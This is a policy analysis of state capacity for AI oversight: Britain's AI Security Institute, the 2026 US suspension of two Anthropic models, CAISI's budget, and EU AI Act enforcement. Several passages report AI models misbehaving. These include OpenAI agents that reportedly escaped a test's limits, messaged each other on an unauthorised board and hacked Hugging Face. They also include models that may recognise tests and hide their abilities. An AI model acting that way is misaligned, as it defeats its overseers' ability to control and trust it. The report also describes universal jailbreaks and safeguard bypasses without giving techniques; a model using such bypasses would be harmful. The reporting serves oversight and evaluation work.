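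Because the institute recruits from the companies it tests, it has to manage conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, its chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, by the time of the report, might soon be worth $900 billion. Moves from government to AI companies are harder to control. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing the state research agency ARIA.

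### Staff, budget and departures

The AI Security Institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, when it advertised for a director in June 2026. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 gives the same technical figure. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. CAISI, its American counterpart, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

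Higher pay takes up little of the budget. If 100 technical staff all earned the level 7 salary, their allowances would cost about £7 million a year, or 11 per cent of the £66 million budget. Their salaries and pensions would come to about £17 million, a quarter of the budget. A government that refused to pay the allowances would save little and risk losing the people who make the rest of the spending useful.

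No official figure for staff turnover at AISI appears to be public, but its leaders have changed often. Ollie Ilott, a former director, became the department's interim head of AI, and Beaumont took over in 2025. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that month that Leung would give up her full-time job for personal reasons but stay on as vice-chair. Temporary contracts like the Head of Testing's add to the turnover, because the institute has to replace people or renew their contracts every couple of years.

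### What the testers found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI gave successive models similar tasks and compared the results with what human specialists can do. Models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025.

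The testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, and found one in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and an attacker could still have got past the second model's safeguards within a day, but the comparison suggests that safeguards can improve quickly when companies work on them.

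AISI has since found that models have become much better at hacking. By May 2026 it had reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, and it published results six days after the company announced the model.

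The AI Security Institute also compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays this short, safeguards on a closed model delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about half a year, after which anyone can download a similar model and remove its protections. The institute can test open models without asking a company for access.

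*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science*, measured how far conversations with language models moved people's political opinions. More than 76,000 people took part (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*), discussing 707 issues with 19 models. Further training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect on persuasiveness, as did making the model larger. Rules that cover only the largest models would therefore miss much of the risk, because a small company can adapt a modest model to persuade.

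AISI's work has led most clearly to changes in companies' safeguards. In one session that The New York Times watched, four testers used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. AISI passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Beaumont says joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks exposed dozens of vulnerabilities. Most of this evidence comes from AISI and its partners, who benefit from a reputation for successful cooperation, and outsiders can't check most of the repairs.

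AISI's advice has also reached the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The same day Burnham called for a G20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) bases this call on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The timing suggests the government planned the two announcements together, so the letter may have supported a decision Burnham had already made. So far the letter has led to a proposal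 to other governments rather than to any new British rule.

### Testing by permission

AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. It depends on the companies' goodwill, and changing this would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

The White House tested that goodwill in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier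 model because "they're American companies". The administration then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days.

Throughout those 17 days AISI had the same staff, salaries and budget, but it could not test new models before their release. In 2024 its main limit had been hiring, which the exemptions and allowances probably made easier, although nobody knows how many recruits would have come on ordinary terms. By September 2026 the limit was access to models, which higher pay would not have improved. A British law could compel companies to submit models, but it would not remove the conflict with Washington. An American company facing a British legal demand and a contrary request from the White House might keep its model off the British market.

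Testers also learn only part of what they need from a finished model. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be accurate if companies share details for particular joint projects but not routinely. Beaumont, for example, describes a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data. Information about training matters because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or hide what it can do. AISI is developing ways to detect this.

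Some failures happen before a company has anything to submit. Onwurah's letter describes how several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked the minister which reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

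AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. It has good reason not to publish working methods for getting past safeguards, but secrecy makes it hard for Parliament and the public to judge its work. Parliament has had trouble even arranging a meeting with AISI. The chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter to de Zoete (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request and had then proposed a date when members were unavailable.

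### Whether outside evaluators could do the work

If good testers are expensive and a government cannot compel access, it might leave testing to independent groups. Britain already has firms in this field, including Apollo Research and Faculty AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see AISI facing growing competition from American non-profits. Outsiders can find serious faults without a government's help. For example, The Star reported that academics in Italy used poetry to trick a model into giving bomb-related instructions.

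A trick like that requires only the model itself, but evaluators need the company's permission to test a model before its release or to study how the company trains it. The company can then decide what they see and how much they may publish, and it may have an honest reason to withhold details that could help its competitors.

Government staff could have an advantage here, since a company might show AISI material in confidence that it would not let a non-profit publish. AISI could then act on the evidence, or at least warn ministers, without helping the company's rivals. But AISI has no legal power to demand this material, so like a non-profit it depends largely on the company's willingness to share it.

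Officials can also work with classified information about weapons and cyber attacks, which most outside groups cannot see. They answer to ministers and, at least in principle, to Parliament. As the Dutch episode suggested, a government that bought all its testing would still need its own staff to judge the results.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify private firms that meet them. The firms could use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which other governments and independent evaluators already use. This arrangement would let AISI's scarce experts concentrate on the hardest questions. But ministers would have to approve widening AISI's remit beyond research, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the proposal could overstretch AISI's technical staff.

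### Whether the rest of government can copy AISI

AISI's 200 people are about 0.04 per cent of Britain's civil servants, who numbered 520,440 in the third quarter of 2025 (Institute for Government, *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, 2026). The civil service has hired many technical staff without offering AISI's terms. Its digital and data profession has grown by 152 per cent since 2016, and by 13.5 per cent between 2024 and 2025. These figures don't measure skill, and some of the increase may only reflect better records of who belongs to which profession. DSIT grew by 17.7 per cent in a year, largely because about 930 digital staff moved there from the Cabinet Office.

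Hiring from outside has become harder for most departments. The number of people joining the civil service fell by more than 30 per cent in the year to March 2025, probably because of recruitment freezes. The government promised a workforce plan for summer 2025, then for the end of that year, then for the first half of 2026. The Institute for Government wants the plan to help leaders dismiss poor performers and bring in talent from outside.

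The civil service also tends to reward people by promoting them. The Institute for Government finds clear evidence that departments have used promotions to make up for a decade or so of pay restraint, and there are now 132 per cent more officials at grades 6 and 7, just below the senior civil service, than in 2010. AISI's allowance instead lets an expert earn more without becoming a manager. AISI's levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary and differ in pay only through the allowance.

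The hiring rules are already spreading, since the Civil Service Commission has extended Class Approvals to other organisations. Paying 1,000 specialists across government an allowance of £50,000 each would cost £50 million a year, less than AISI's annual budget, so money is not a serious obstacle. Departments would find it harder to explain to other staff why a colleague on the same grade earns nearly twice as much. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* also treats these appointments as time-limited, which suits a research project better than a tax office that needs the same engineers for twenty years.

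AISI's other attractions would be even harder to copy. Researchers accept a fraction of their market pay partly because they get to test unreleased frontier models and advise the prime minister on what they find. A department that needs an engineer to repair an old benefits system can offer the same allowance and quick interviews, but it would probably have to pay more than AISI does to attract someone equally good.

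## The United States in June 2026: blocking two AI models

Britain's AI Security Institute can find faults in a model but cannot stop a company from releasing it. In June 2026 the US government blocked two models at once. Its own testers at CAISI, a small Commerce Department office with a strong technical reputation, seem to have had little influence on the decision. The episode helps separate two explanations for why a government might handle powerful AI poorly: it has too few experts, or nobody has to listen to the experts it has.

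### From release to restoration

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to share frontier models with the government before release. According to S&P Global (2026), a developer could give the government access up to 30 days before release and agree with officials which "trusted partners" should get the model early. Participation was voluntary. Agencies had until August to design a formal process for assessing how well models could hack.

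On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company put strong safeguards on Fable 5 and offered it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Before the launch, US agencies, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

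The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass those safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter, which barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, under threat of civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

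The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The next day, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

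Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) independently reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its wider group of partners, including foreign ones.

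### Who made the decision

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, and said the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

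*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives a different account. It describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly knew what the model could do, but neither fact appears to have mattered much. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. Transformer has some stake in the subject, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, where Watney makes the case for a better-funded CAISI.

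The two accounts differ on whether CAISI's findings supported the order, and Kessler did not tell the committee what CAISI found. The only public statement about the findings comes from Anthropic, which says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view before 12 June, the department either overruled its own experts or did not ask them. If CAISI reached it during the negotiations, Kessler's account could be right. CAISI has published nothing about this, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

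### Whether the order was justified

The case for the order rests on what the underlying model can do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep members of the public from using the same abilities through Fable 5. If those safeguards fail, hostile states could use the model while the government waits for a careful study. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), a risk consultancy's briefing, reports that the White House feared China would gain access. Administration officials also maintain that Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

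Under this pressure, Anthropic trained a new filter within three weeks. By the company's own measurement, the filter blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

Anthropic disputed that there had been much to fix. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models and found that several could identify the same software flaws. All eight models tested on the most serious task, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could do what Fable 5 had done. On that evidence, blocking Fable 5 took no capability away from attackers. Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to every developer, would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can make unbreakable safeguards. The new filter also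 blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and no independent body has published a check of it. But the order was also poorly matched to the danger, because it barred only foreigners, and a way past the safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The order kept the model from American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

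Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power it used. Officials can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says these letters have usually concerned sales of chips and chip-making equipment to named customers in China, and calls the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to every foreign national.

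It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's servers, and BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about.

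In May 2025, Trump's officials had rescinded a better-fitting Biden administration rule, which would have created a control category for model weights. But the weights of a model like Fable 5 need never leave the United States for people abroad to use it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that export law was not designed to control this kind of access. Legion Legaltech, which uses Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June.

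Members of Congress from both parties also questioned the approach. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) is a letter from Representative Liccardo's office with questions for Lutnick about a "significant new application" of export law to AI. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not mean more national security.

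Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for reviews that OpenAI called unsustainable. The public evidence supports giving the government power to stop a dangerous release, but it does not show that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to need stopping. Anthropic also favours such a power if a law sets out a fair and technically grounded process.

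### The office that tests models

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

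Accounts of CAISI's budget differ because some of the money is a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, and a government technology fund lent CAISI another $10 million spread over 2025 and 2026, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. AISI has almost six times as much money by that measure. Its staff of about 200 is more than three times the size of CAISI's, so CAISI probably has fewer than 70 people.

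The office has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Neither Burns nor Fall had time to build much influence in Washington.

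In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to allow the research to be released where possible, because CAISI's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in the Chinese DeepSeek models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). NIST still released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and it has invited comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. The public cannot learn from either publication how safe a new American model is.

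### What a fully equipped office would cost

Watney's figure of $84 million a year matches an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. After talking to organisations that evaluate AI, IFP estimated how many people CAISI would need for each task it was given by Trump's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for every employee, which is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington and almost exactly AISI's highest salary. Benefits and other employment costs bring the total to about $350,000 per employee. The table shows IFP's costs for four groups of tasks and the number of staff each amount would pay for at that rate.

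| Work | Cost a year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |

These sums add up to $52 million, or about 150 people. IFP then adds one support employee for every six to ten specialists, and 10 per cent for overheads. On top of that larger amount it allows 10 per cent for contractors and 8 per cent for computing. With one support employee for every six specialists, the total comes to

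$52.0 million × 7/6 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $79 million.

The published $84 million therefore probably covers more managers and operations staff than this ratio would give. IFP acknowledges that a single salary for everyone is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

IFP also estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests and draft basic standards, but would have little time for industry or other governments. Trump's 2027 budget requested $27 million for CAISI, though officials wrote it before Anthropic's first Mythos model showed how quickly AI was getting better at hacking. In the same budget season BIS, which controls exports, asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, an increase large enough to fund the full version of CAISI twice.

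The Commerce Department could provide much of the money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70 per cent of it between projects. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 per cent of that movable money and leave less for NIST's other laboratories. CAISI's small budget is largely a matter of priorities, as Watney argued.

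### Bills to fund the office and fix its role

No law gives CAISI its present duties, so a commerce secretary can change or drop them. On 25 June, during the shutdown, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the office into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the office needed. A House rule on new spending was also an obstacle. Even if the bill passed, the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year.

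A more ambitious draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have authorised the $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors for frontier AI companies. The companies would have had to employ an auditor but could have ignored its advice. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed this, which all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Bills that have not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced.

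### Too little expertise or too little authority

Some evidence does point to a lack of expertise. Amazon, not CAISI, found the weakness that led to the order. Transformer also notes that the safety documents for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but an office with a fraction of AISI's staff would probably find fewer.

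However, a shortage of experts doesn't explain the decision on 12 June. The order depended on the fairly narrow question of whether Fable 5 without its safeguards could do anything that other models could not. Anthropic published a provisional answer on the evening it received the letter. CAISI had already examined the model, and its testers could have checked that answer within days. An office with $84 million might have spotted the problem sooner, but Lutnick could still have ignored it.

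If the law had required the commerce secretary to obtain a written finding from CAISI, and to publish at least a summary, before blocking a model, CAISI's existing staff could probably have produced one. The comparison with other models would then have been on record before the order took effect. Lutnick could still have blocked Fable 5, but he would have had to explain why. The main constraint in June was therefore the experts' limited authority within government. The government had ample power over the company in practice, although its legal authority was doubtful.

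With more authority, CAISI would soon need more staff. If every large developer had to wait for its finding before releasing a model, fewer than 70 people could delay releases across the industry, and companies would have a good reason to lobby for the rule's repeal. IFP's cost estimate matters most in that situation.

The executive order of 2 June did little to settle who has the final say. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and left CAISI with a secondary role. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. That threat makes the voluntary scheme less voluntary than it looks, and companies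 cannot know in advance what would lead the government to use those tools.

### Moving the testers closer to the White House

In the autumn the administration began to move CAISI closer to decision-makers. It also renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following the president's instruction to federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", which Morales (2026) reported in September in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The renaming gave the office no power over companies. Its duties, listed on NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests. They also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments,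 an odd task for an office that is supposed to judge whether that technology is safe.

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage CAISSI six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November CAISSI had no permanent leader, and the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

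The change might fix part of what went wrong in June, because advisers who sit near the president's staff are harder to leave out. Supporters told the Associated Press that the change could bring the office prominence and perhaps money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Their fear is reasonable, because the administration had already removed one director for reasons that had little to do with competence and had stopped most of the office's publishing.

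The Associated Press compares the office with the federal agency for road safety, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards. Carmakers and drivers can therefore see when a minister overrules the agency's engineers. CAISSI's testers have gained easier access to decision-makers but no protection if their findings are unwelcome. If they publish little and report to the people they advise, voters will find it hard to tell whether the next decision to block or allow a model rests on evidence.

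### What the shutdown showed other countries

The order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from users in every allied country in one evening. Faster planning decisions or a shorter grid queue abroad would not have prevented this. Hiring did not help either. Britain had recruited some of the best government testers in the world, and they had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but British users still lost the model.

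Hosting the servers would not have secured a country's access, because Lutnick's letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. A copy of Fable 5 running in London or Abu Dhabi would also have needed a licence. That weakens Leicht's proposal to trade powered sites for guaranteed access, since an American company cannot honour such a guarantee against an order from its own government. Leicht's other argument, that companies with investments abroad would lobby Washington, has better support. Access returned after senior officials pressed for it, and business leaders were among those with influence. But such lobbying helps a foreign government only when the companies' interests match its own.

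The damage in June was limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or ministries could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products kept working. The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more to allies because, according to Axios, it held back their cyber defences. A similar letter about a model that public services had used for a year would do far more harm. Lutnick's second letter, which listed approved organisations, shows that Washington could also restore access selectively.

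Countries that lose access can turn to open models. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the shutdown. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it as probably the most capable open model at its release, about level with an American model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 in hacking. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that American restrictions make such models more attractive, and adds that GLM-5.2 can be as little as a quarter of the price of comparable American models.

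Ordinary state capacity matters more at this point. To run an open model itself, a government needs computers, engineers and contracts that let it change suppliers quickly. It also needs someone who can judge whether a Chinese model is safe to use in a ministry, and CAISI's own results on that question were mixed. These capacities would have shortened the disruption after a country lost access to Fable 5, though they would not have prevented the loss.

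The switch could also make AI harder to control. If the order drove foreign users from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2, they moved from a model that its maker monitors to one that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

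## The European Union: staffing and enforcing the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires companies to document and control the risks of their AI and sets out which public bodies must check that they do. CAISI's testers in the United States have no law that defines their role or gives them similar authority. But the EU has struggled to provide the staff and technical rules that its law depends on.

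### What the Act asks of governments

Each of the 27 member states must name at least two authorities. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale and acts against those that break the rules. A notifying authority approves the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems before anyone can sell them. One market surveillance authority also serves as the country's single point of contact. States may give these jobs to any kind of public body, according to *The AI Act*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities and report their funding and staff numbers to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

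The Commission itself, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many different tasks.

The Act states most duties for high-risk systems broadly, for example that they must be accurate and that people must be able to oversee them. European standards organisations have to turn these duties into technical specifications. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what "accurate" means for a program that sorts job applications, and national inspectors might disagree.

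### Few states named their authorities on time

Most member states missed the August 2025 deadline, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's public list of contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

That count probably understates how many states had chosen an authority, because a government can pick one before completing the formalities. *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), a May 2025 guide from the law firm Clyde & Co, already listed named authorities in Lithuania and Luxembourg, while Italy's government had only proposed its cybersecurity agency. But delays continued well into 2026. On 6 August, days after new rules on chatbots and deepfakes took effect, B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026)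 that Denmark had yet to name a national supervisor and that Danes had no national route for complaints. That month, the European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on states naming their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

Equipping an authority is harder than naming one, because it takes engineers and not just a decision and perhaps a short law. Outsiders can hardly tell which states have those engineers, because governments report their staff and budgets to the Commission and not to the public. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that national officials complain of capacity constraints and of structures that differ from country to country.

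Small states have a harder task because a medical AI system is no easier to inspect in Malta than in Germany. If each member state needed only ten people who could examine such systems, the EU would need 270, nearly twice the staff of the AI Office. Ireland has tried to avoid building one large agency by using what *EU AI Act*, a guide by the accountancy firm BDO, calls a distributed model. Existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors, and a new national AI office coordinates them. This spreads technical staff thinly unless the regulators share them.

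### Late standards

The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the main standards by 30 April 2025. The EU had not yet agreed the final text of the Act, so the committees began drafting without knowing exactly what the law would require. In July 2026, some 15 months after the deadline, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still described the standards as forthcoming.

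More civil servants would not necessarily have sped up the standards, because the committees that write them work by consensus and consist largely of experts sent by companies and national standards bodies. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if standards fail to appear, but those were late too.

### The AI Office's staff

In May 2024 the Commission said that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). In July 2026 a Commission official put the number at 145 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Of these, 72 enforced the rules for general-purpose models, with 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit. The other half worked on other things, such as promoting AI in industry. *EU AI Act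 enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety unit at 36.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that most of the AI Office's safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That suggests 20 to 40 technical staff, compared with more than 100 at Britain's AISI. The Office does better than other European governments. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) calls it "comparatively well-staffed", though with a focused mandate and a relatively limited budget.

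The AI Office was slow to fill its most important technical posts. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024) criticized it for having neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its creation. By contrast, within three months of its founding, AISI had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier companies. Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024, but the Commission was still recruiting the following May (Euronews, 2025). By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. Matthieu Delescluse was eventually appointed head of the safety unit (MLex, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

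Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's hiring difficulties to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from a balanced range of member states.

The Commission plans to add posts, but fewer than the Office wanted. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people. By July 2026 the Commission was proposing 38 posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 people joined the two enforcement units, those units would have 110 staff. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. An article in the European Business Review called for more than 200, the size Virkkunen had promised for the team that enforces the EU's law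 on online platforms.

### Powers since August 2026

Companies that make general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

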